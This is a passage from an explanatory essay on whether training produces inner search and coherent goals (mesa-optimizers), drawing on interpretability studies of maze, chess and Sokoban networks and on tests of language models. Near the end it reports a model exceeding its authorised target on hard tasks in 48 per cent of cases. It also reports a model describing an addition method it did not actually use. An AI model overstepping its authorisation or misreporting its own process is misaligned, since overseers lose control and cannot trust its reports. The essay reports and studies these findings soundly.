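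Hubinger and colleagues also use people as proof that training can produce an optimizer. They compare evolution to a training process and write that human behaviour comes partly from goal-directed optimization algorithms in the brain. They call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Their evidence is that people do things for which evolution never prepared them, such as building computers. This shows that people have a wide range of abilities, but not what kind of process in the brain designed the computers. When a commenter on Vendrov's post claimed that search is central to human abilities, the reply was that people owe their success mainly to language and accumulated culture.

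Even if brains do search, the compactness argument gives a reason not to assume that AI systems do too. A human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's hundred trillion connections between neurons. Evolution therefore had to find compressed instructions for building a brain. Vendrov and Hubinger et al. both point out that gradient descent sets every weight directly and has no such bottleneck. The pressure that might have produced a planner in people is therefore weaker in AI training, which makes it less likely that AI systems will develop one.

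### Problems with no stored answer

Ruthenis offered Wentworth an argument for generality that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face situations unlike any they have met before, so they can't have memorised the right response, or even one close to it. He wrote that if failure is fatal, this creates a direct pressure towards generality and not just a bias. The pressure is stronger on an agent that must do well in whole environments it has never seen, which he suspects is how human intelligence arose. He added that developers already do something similar when they avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this.

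The argument works without the remark about human intelligence. Suppose a network has to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 9,000 × 9,000 = 81 million pairs, so a network that had memorised a million answers would get about 1 in 81 new questions right. Training on fresh pairs would favour any change that helped it answer the others.

New situations make memorising useless, but a network could handle them with either search or general rules. Long multiplication, for example, is a general rule that works for every pair of numbers, and it has no goal input that an engineer could change. Vendrov suggested AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, as a system that plays a very complex game well and probably doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts. He was guessing about how the program works inside.

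To favour a retargetable planner in particular, training would have to vary the goals as well as the situations. A network with room for only a hundred sets of rules can't store a separate set for each of a thousand goals. It could still handle many of them by storing where each action usually leads, as people seemed to do in the experiment with swapped prizes. Training on new goals in places whose layout also keeps changing would favour planning more strongly.

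### Trading in circles

None of this shows that a system which searches will have one consistent goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it will and call the assumption reasonable, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Writers who want stronger support for coherence usually turn to money-pump arguments.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a man who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. If he will pay a cent each time to swap his slice for one he prefers, a trader can move him from mushroom to pineapple to onion and back to mushroom, leaving him with the slice he started with and three cents less.

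| Trade | Slice he now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | $1.00 |
| Swaps mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | $0.99 |
| Swaps pineapple for onion | Onion | $0.98 |
| Swaps onion for mushroom | Mushroom | $0.97 |

He has the slice he started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds he has one cent left. Theorists call this a dominated strategy, because he could have kept his first slice and all his money. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste money on taxis even if no one tries to cheat her.

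The same thing can happen to someone who never states a circular preference. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange she bought, but got only two apples for one orange and three for another when she traded them back. If her trades had been consistent with a single exchange rate, she couldn't have lost fruit this way.

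More generally, an agent that never follows a dominated strategy behaves as though it has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and picks the outcome with the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, it behaves as though it weights each number by a probability.

This argument improves on Ruthenis's because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to be consistent. Anyone can check the loss by counting apples. It also goes further than the measurements of Dutch households by giving a reason why inconsistency should lead to losses in general.

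### Which preferences count

Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Whatever an agent does, it maximises the function that gives 1 to its exact history of behaviour and 0 to every other history. The man with the pizza maximises a function that rewards swapping slices in a circle, and a robot that twitches at random maximises one that rewards those particular twitches. If every behaviour counts as coherent, coherence can't imply that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense.

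*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but holds that he missed an important connection between coherence and goals. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it. Ngo later lost confidence in two definitions he had used.

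Circular trading counts as a mistake again if the utility function scores only outcomes, such as which slice the man ends up with and how much money he has, and ignores how he got there. Shah replies that this restriction is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theorems.

Intuitions about people make the assumption look more obvious than it is. Readers know what customers want from a pizza shop, so they take it for granted that slices and money matter and the sequence of swaps doesn't. But a child will pay for a roundabout ride that leaves her where she got on, and nobody thinks she has been cheated, because she wanted the ride. An observer can tell her apart from the man with the pizza only by knowing what each of them cares about, and the theorems don't contain that information.

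Yudkowsky has since replied with a claim about training that needs no such intuition. Many training methods grade an AI system on the results of its actions. A system that goes in circles gets worse grades, so training should remove any preference for doing so. This is a good argument for the tasks on which developers grade the system, but it depends on how developers choose to train and is no longer a theorem about all capable minds. Shah can accept it, since he also thinks developers are likely to build goal-directed systems, for reasons unrelated to the theorems.

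Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't make it inevitable. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* raises the possibility that this pressure is too weak to matter, and notes that it acts only on things that already have preferences. A calculator, for example, won't become more consistent to avoid losses, because it has no preferences.

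*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes another assumption. The theorems usually require preferences to be complete, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't rank a nursing job at £30,000 against a career in music. If she were indifferent, she would choose nursing once it paid another £500, but she still can't decide. She might swap the nursing job for music, then swap music for the same nursing job at £29,000, and end up £1,000 worse off. She can avoid this loss and still have incomplete preferences if she remembers which options she has turned down and refuses any that are worse than one of them.

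One critic of the post replied that completeness seemed quite reasonable, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish. The request is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof without establishing completeness. Whether preferences must be complete matters for the argument with shard theory, because a mind with several unmerged values might well have incomplete preferences like this woman's.

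Even if training did produce an AI system whose choices all fitted one ranking of outcomes, an engineer who wanted to retarget it would still have to find that ranking inside it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who tries to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, his decisions will fit some price per life. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, with none in between. His decisions then fit any price in that range. He may never have thought of a price at all, so an engineer who could read his brain perfectly might find no number there to change.

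## Search inside networks trained on games

Engineers can record every number inside a neural network while it works, which nobody can do with a human brain. Researchers have studied networks trained on games this way to see whether training produces the inner search that Hubinger and colleagues predicted. Games are convenient because a plan has an obvious form, such as a list of future moves, and researchers can check it against what the network does next.

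### Reading a plan and editing it

While a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. If the network has a plan, the activations must contain it. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small separate program that takes activations as its input and guesses some fact, such as which way a box will move. The simplest kind gives every possible answer its own list of weights and computes

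score(answer) = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where the g's are activations and the w's are that answer's weights. The answer with the highest score wins. Suppose there are two activations, 1 and 2. If the weights for "push up" are 2 and −1, and the weights for "never push" are 0 and 1, the scores are 0 and 2, and the probe predicts that the box will stay where it is.

An accurate probe can mislead, because the probe may compute the answer itself. In one case, a network learned to predict legal moves in Othello, and a probe recovered the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of about 2 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this probe was more complicated than the kind described above, so the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board state. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the same kind of probe failed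 on an untrained network with random weights, which makes this less likely.

The network may also contain information that it never uses. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, gives the example of a probe for king safety in chess, which might instead be detecting how many pieces are left.

To rule this out, researchers change the activations and watch what the network does. In the example, adding the "push up" weights changes the activations from 1 and 2 to 3 and 1. The scores become 5 and 1, so the probe now predicts an upward push. If the network then pushes the box up, it was using that information. If it carries on as before, the probe had found something that doesn't affect its behaviour. A failed edit doesn't prove the network has no plan, since the plan may be in a form the probe can't read.

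### Cheese and the top right corner

In an early study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals rather than plans in a network with 3.5 million weights that finds its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. The researchers then put it in other places.

In about 5,000 mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at a fork, and the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Predictions based on three distances were right about whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number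 of steps. A planner looking for the shortest walk would ignore straight-line distance, because cheese on the other side of a wall may be a long walk away. The behaviour is closer to shard theory's picture of values as influences that depend on the situation than to that of such a planner.

The researchers then tried to redirect the network. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of activations corresponding to positions in the maze, and 11 of these tracked the cheese. Copying those 11 from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations across all 128 channels often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

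This looks like a small-scale version of Wentworth's proposal, but it worked only partly. The edit was less effective for places further from the usual route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track cheese. The edit also seems to redirect the network by giving it a false location for the cheese, without changing its goal. Mini and colleagues did not test whether the network looks ahead, and their results can be explained without assuming that it does.

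### A chess network's next move but one

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program, so any look-ahead would have to happen inside the network. The network has 109 million weights, takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move.

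In one of the researchers' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then wins by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of that move, although nothing happens on h4 until White's second move. To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the run on the original.

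Copying the activations for the square of White's second move in one of the later layers lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The researchers also copied the activations for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square. The average effect of this would reduce 50 per cent only to about 37. A probe could also predict White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

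The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it didn't, because such puzzles probably need look-ahead. Their results show that the network sometimes looks ahead, but they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary games. The researchers also followed only the best line of play in each puzzle, so a network that had learned to recognise one promising sequence would pass the test without comparing it with others.

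*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested a chess network on 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to evaluate more than one. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in the network, though the trace of the fourth was faint.

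It is less clear whether this look-ahead is a single mechanism. Leela's network is a transformer, and its attention heads pass information from one square to another. Jenner and colleagues found one head that often carried information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Cruz found that this head mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move and the player then moved elsewhere. When all three moves landed on the same square, two other heads mattered more, and for some patterns no single head had much effect. But the network seemed to handle the second, third and fourth moves in similar ways. *Searching for Search* suggests that a transformer might end up with such a mixture because its layers don't share weights, so it has to learn a procedure again for every layer that uses it.

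### Solving a puzzle and playing the wrong move

The same network sometimes finds the right move and then doesn't play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, its top choice was the correct move at some middle layer but not at the final one. The researchers repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as before.

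In 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, the solution involved giving up a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken the preference for safe play, the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten solutions.

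Look-ahead is therefore only one influence on the move, and others can override it. In the experiment by Huys and colleagues, people seem to have stopped thinking a plan through once it reached a large loss. Leela's network did compute what followed the sacrifice, but later layers overrode the result. An engineer who retargeted the look-ahead would still have to deal with the later layers.

### Pushing boxes

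In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. The networks in these studies learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a planning procedure. They have three layers, which run three times before every move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction in which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. A probe given only the 32 activations for one square in one layer did far better than one given the board itself. Its predictions formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes became more accurate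 when the network had extra time before its first move.

The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's "never" weights to the squares on the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made similar edits with random weights.

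| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on hard standard levels and changed the direction of a box as intended 49.3 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when a change to any of the three other directions counted as a success, excluding pushes that would obviously trap the box. Their probe could predict more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

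The network sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, though every step slightly reduces its reward. The researchers found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and that forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The circles seem to give the network time to compute before it makes a move it can't undo.

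### Paths that grow from both ends

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared them, though they had low confidence in this result. Extra time also helped on different levels from those where A* has to examine more positions, which suggested the network used some other method.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, revised this account by examining the network's weights. They found channels that each stand for a direction. A high activation at a square means that the network plans to move a box on that square in that direction.

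1. Some weights start short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A wall produces a negative activation, which travels back along the path and erases its last few squares, so that another path can take over.
4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the slightly stronger one wins.

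So the network does hold competing paths and select among them, which the earlier study had failed to detect. Erasing what 59 of these path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. The researchers found the same features in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points.

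This is the best evidence from the three games that training can produce one reusable planning mechanism, since the same weights extend paths and undo them anywhere on the board. But the engineers built in part of that reuse, which Leela's network lacks, by choosing a type of network that applies the same weights to every square and runs its layers repeatedly.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, with the path activations acting as its measure of value. Hubinger and colleagues required a mesa-optimizer to have an objective stored inside it, and the Sokoban network meets this requirement only in part. Training penalized the network for every step, but the path activations don't record how long a path is. The network prefers short paths because their two ends join sooner. If each end grows by one square per round, a path of 8 squares is complete after 4 rounds and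 a path of 14 after 7, by which time the shorter one has usually won. The researchers got the network to take the longer of two paths, but only by interfering with how the paths grew, because there was no number encoding a preference for shorter paths that they could reverse.

### A new route is not a new goal

All three groups of researchers changed what a network did, but the goal that training had given it stayed much the same.

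| Network | What the edits changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Where the network went | The pull towards cheese and towards the corner |
| Leela | Which move it preferred | Playing to win |
| Sokoban | Which route it or a box took | Getting boxes onto targets |

The Sokoban experiments show the difference most clearly. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a network into a poor plan and then stopped editing it, the network usually made a better plan and followed that instead, apparently because the edits had changed its plan without changing its goal.

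The Sokoban network accepts a new arrangement of boxes and targets in every level, so it is retargetable in the way a route planner is. It also represents target locations in separate channels, and an engineer might be able to move a target by editing those channels. Wentworth's definition requires much more than accepting new layouts, and a network that can put boxes on any target may be useless for keeping boxes away from targets.

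Some of what these networks have learned would probably remain useful if the goal changed. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the 360 attention heads in Leela's network follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. A player who was trying to lose all her pieces would still need to know where a knight can go. Likewise, the weights that extend a path in Sokoban encode how boxes move, whatever the player's goal. This supports Wentworth's claim that many heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal.

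Other parts are specific to the old goal. For example, a preference for safe moves would hurt a player who was trying to lose. The Sokoban edits tended to fail when they would have trapped a box, so a new goal of trapping boxes would probably run into the same problem. An experimenter could measure this by giving the network the new goal, retraining only the part that recognises success, and counting how many levels it still solves.

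### Small networks with one game each

These studies show that ordinary training can produce look-ahead without anyone programming it. This removes one objection to the argument from selection, that training by small improvements might never reach a search procedure. Vendrov acknowledged that search might work better in tasks without shortcuts. Sokoban is such a task, because a greedy first push often makes the level unsolvable.

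These studies provide little evidence about how common search is, because the researchers picked games that reward planning. They studied the Sokoban network because earlier work had found that it behaved like a planner, and they tested Leela on puzzles chosen for needing look-ahead. Sokoban also suits the network unusually well, since both are grids and a box moves only to a neighbouring square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a second type of network, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

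The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied is also small, with about 1.3 million weights, and it was trained only to play Sokoban. It planned well on boards somewhat larger than those it had trained on, and after the researchers strengthened the weights that extend paths, it solved a level of 40 squares by 40. These results show greater range within one game. The network can't be tested on other kinds of planning, such as planning a shopping trip, because it only takes Sokoban boards as input.

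The networks therefore give little support to carry-over. They share some features with human planners, such as pausing to compute before a move that can't be undone. But Wentworth's human evidence is of one person doing very different jobs, and each of these networks does only one. A better test would train one network on many games with conflicting goals, such as pushing boxes onto targets in one level and keeping them off in the next, and then check whether the same weights produce the plans for both. Language models train on far more varied material, so they come closer to those conditions than any of these networks.

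## Language models as evidence

Users can ask a language model, but not a Sokoban network, to plan a shopping trip. Developers first train a language model to predict text on a wide range of subjects, then reward it for completing tasks. An agent is a language model that can also run commands on a computer, read the results and continue until it judges the task finished. A user might ask an agent to find out why a website keeps crashing, and later ask it to compare the pension rules of five countries. The agent may work for hours on each task, and it uses the same weights for both, with only the text of the request changed.

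The agent as a whole is therefore retargetable over a wide range of goals, and anyone can check this without introspection. But the observation has the same limit as Wentworth's list of his colleague's jobs. The request enters the network along with the rest of its input, and the agent's success doesn't show that one part of the network receives the goal and plans for it.

The request may also be only a subgoal, as finding housing for thirteen people probably was for Wentworth's colleague. Agents act on requests because they were trained to do what users ask, and they were also trained to refuse some requests. Typing in a new goal doesn't change that outer disposition, but Wentworth wants to replace the outermost goal.

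### How long a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long it takes people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

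Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. METR's uncertainty interval for the second figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and too few were left to show where it would start to fail. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

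A long horizon doesn't mean that a model is reliable on shorter tasks. Suppose two models both have a horizon of 60 minutes, but k is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks, while the second reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of less than 4 minutes.

This helps explain why figures from real work look so different. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon for research tasks inside AI companies at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Both estimates can be roughly right if success falls slowly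 as tasks get longer.

Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalise mistakes.

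METR has since responded to some of this with newer tests of public models, presented in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

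A single planner with uneven knowledge would produce this pattern, since people are also better at some goals than others. A large collection of skills would also produce it, if they were acquired mostly where developers can check answers automatically and reward the right ones.

### Stored skill and new games

Ruthenis argued in 2023 that language models had the second structure, with an enormous stock of ready-made methods and no fluid intelligence for solving new problems. One of his examples is a sum in which a made-up word stands for a number. A model gets it right although it has probably never seen the word. He supposes that training has built a procedure with a blank for the variable's name, and that the model fills in the blank. In his account, that procedure sits below a broader one for solving equations, which sits below one for doing mathematics. Training adds procedures to this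 tree, but the finished model can't add any.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general reasoning, designs problems meant to require more than this. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on LessWrong, reports results for a version with short answers. Without writing out any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1 per cent right and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, got 55 per cent.

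ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's score depends heavily on what it can remember. In the Standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, using OpenAI features built for this, and condenses long conversations so it can continue using them.

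| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

People can solve all the games. ARC Prize earlier tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels.

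Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards, then one for combat, then one for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what had happened in the game. Helm-Burger had proposed testing whether a system can generate a new heuristic for a new task, and Astra appears to pass.

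This result counts against the view that a model only fills in blanks, though Ruthenis partly anticipated it. He wrote that success at a new game would prove little, because the game might be similar to ones the model already knew. Maze-solving programs are common in textbooks, and ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Astra may have combined familiar methods in an unfamiliar order.

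He also cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs as evidence that models' ideas were stale. That evidence has weakened. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. In *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, the commentator Zvi writes that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. OpenAI is describing its own model, and Zvi credits a person as well as a model. If these claims hold up, Ruthenis can no longer cite an absence of discoveries.

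He could still say that a large enough stock of methods covers mathematics too. But then his theory no longer predicts what models will fail at, and it gives little reason to expect a sharp change when AI systems gain something other than stored skill.

A better defence is that he was right about the models of 2023 and that later ones crossed his threshold. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on solving problems by trial and reward, and in the Standard set-up Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 while Astra scored 62.7. (The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports made the rise look larger by comparing Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9.) But OpenAI tripled Sol's own score by letting it keep its reasoning and condense its conversations, without changing the model. Because better memory alone can raise the score this sharply,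 scores can't show whether a new kind of process has appeared inside the network.

### Rhymes and sums

Researchers have to trace a language model's internal computation to find out how it reaches its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network, made of units called features that mostly correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced which others, then edited the original network to check the result.

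Researchers gave a language model a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted the concept "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

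So the model chose how the line would end, then wrote towards that ending. This goes further than the edits to the Sokoban network, which mostly changed the route, because here the researchers changed the endpoint and the model found new words to reach it. But the endpoint was a single word about one line away, and the study doesn't show that the same machinery would plan a proof or a journey. The researchers also said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

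Their study of mental addition is more relevant to introspection. When asked for 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the answer was around 92, and the other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave the right answer, 95, which is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5.

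The researchers could check the model's report directly, because they could follow the computation that produced the answer. The report didn't match it. Psychologists rarely have a record of the process a person is describing. Morris and colleagues, for example, had to infer people's methods from a hundred choices, and their inference could be wrong in some cases.

The model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but it learned to add by having its answers to sums corrected. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. Ericsson and Simon described a similar mistake in people who, when asked how they generally do something, say how it should be done.

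The comparison is limited because the model answered in one step, much as a person retrieves 3 + 4 = 7, and Ericsson and Simon wouldn't expect a person to report any steps in that case either. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in her head, however, may really carry the 1 and notice doing so. The finding shows that a system can fluently explain a correct, conventional method that it didn't use, but it doesn't show how often people's explanations of their own thinking are false.

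### Detecting an inserted concept

Lindsey (2025) tested models' access to their own states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations on text about some concept, or on text in capitals, and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. He used the difference to represent the concept. He then added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might be inserting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one.

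Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials when it was inserted at the most favourable strength and place in the network. It almost never reported a concept when Lindsey had inserted nothing. In the successful trials, it often reported that something was there before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own words. It didn't notice weak insertions, and strong ones made its output incoherent.

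The low rate of false alarms makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a model could answer correctly without observing itself in any useful sense. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), Hahami and colleagues found that inserting a concept into a small open model made it more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general. This bias fully accounted for its apparent success at detecting insertions. The same model did much better than chance when asked which of several sentences had received an insertion, so it seems to have had some sensitivity to its own states that the yes-or-no question couldn't measure.

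In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald compared models' answers about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model had private access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than a similar model's answers did, but they didn't. By contrast, Morris and colleagues found that people's accounts of their own choices were more accurate than observers' guesses.

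*Self-Interpretability* reached a more favourable result for a different kind of report. The researchers trained models to make choices, such as which flat or loan to take, according to randomly generated weights, then asked them how much each feature mattered. The models' answers tracked the weights, and because the weights were random, the models couldn't have taken those answers from human writing about flats. But the models were again reporting what mattered in a choice, which people also do well, rather than the steps that led to it.

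### Preferences and mistakes

Researchers can also test the coherence claim on language models, which can be asked thousands of questions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving an animal, and checked how well a single ranking fitted all of each model's answers. Larger models were more consistent. Circular preferences, like the pizza buyer's, became rarer as models grew, and occurred less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest. A model that answered at random would produce them a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices among three options are circular.

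This is evidence that consistency grows with ability, and it doesn't rely on Ruthenis's wish to be consistent. But the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so the test couldn't detect incomplete preferences, like those of the woman who couldn't rank nursing against music. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that the preferences models express in surveys can shift with details of the format. And since people broadly agree that saving ten lives is better than saving one, a model could learn much of a consistent ranking from what people write. Consistent answers also don't guarantee that an agent will act consistently over several hours.

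Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) looked at what models get wrong, in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divided errors into a systematic part and a random part, which for numerical answers gives

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 13 every time has a bias of 3 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first makes the same mistake each time.

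They found that the random part of models' errors grew as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Bigger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that more thought draws a mind towards a single goal, though the study measured mistakes rather than aims. If an agent with one fixed aim had a 2 per cent chance of a random slip at each step, it would complete 20 steps without a slip about 67 per cent of the time, and 100 steps only about 13 per cent of the time. Its results would vary more on longer tasks even though its aim stayed the same.

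Checking its work can also make an agent's errors more systematic, because it may remove random slips but keep any mistake built into the agent's aims. Some errors on hard tasks do follow a consistent pattern. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, models faced tasks that were difficult or impossible within the limits they had been given. Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses for the public version, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while its successor, Astra, never did. This difference suggests that the tendency depends on how developers trained each model rather than on ability.

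### Reasoning in writing

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which removes the fixed limit on computation that Vendrov emphasised. The text often looks like search. A model proposes an approach, finds that it fails, goes back to an earlier point and tries another. One could argue that writing turns a collection of learned reactions into a general planner, just as pen and paper let a person solve problems too large to hold in mind.

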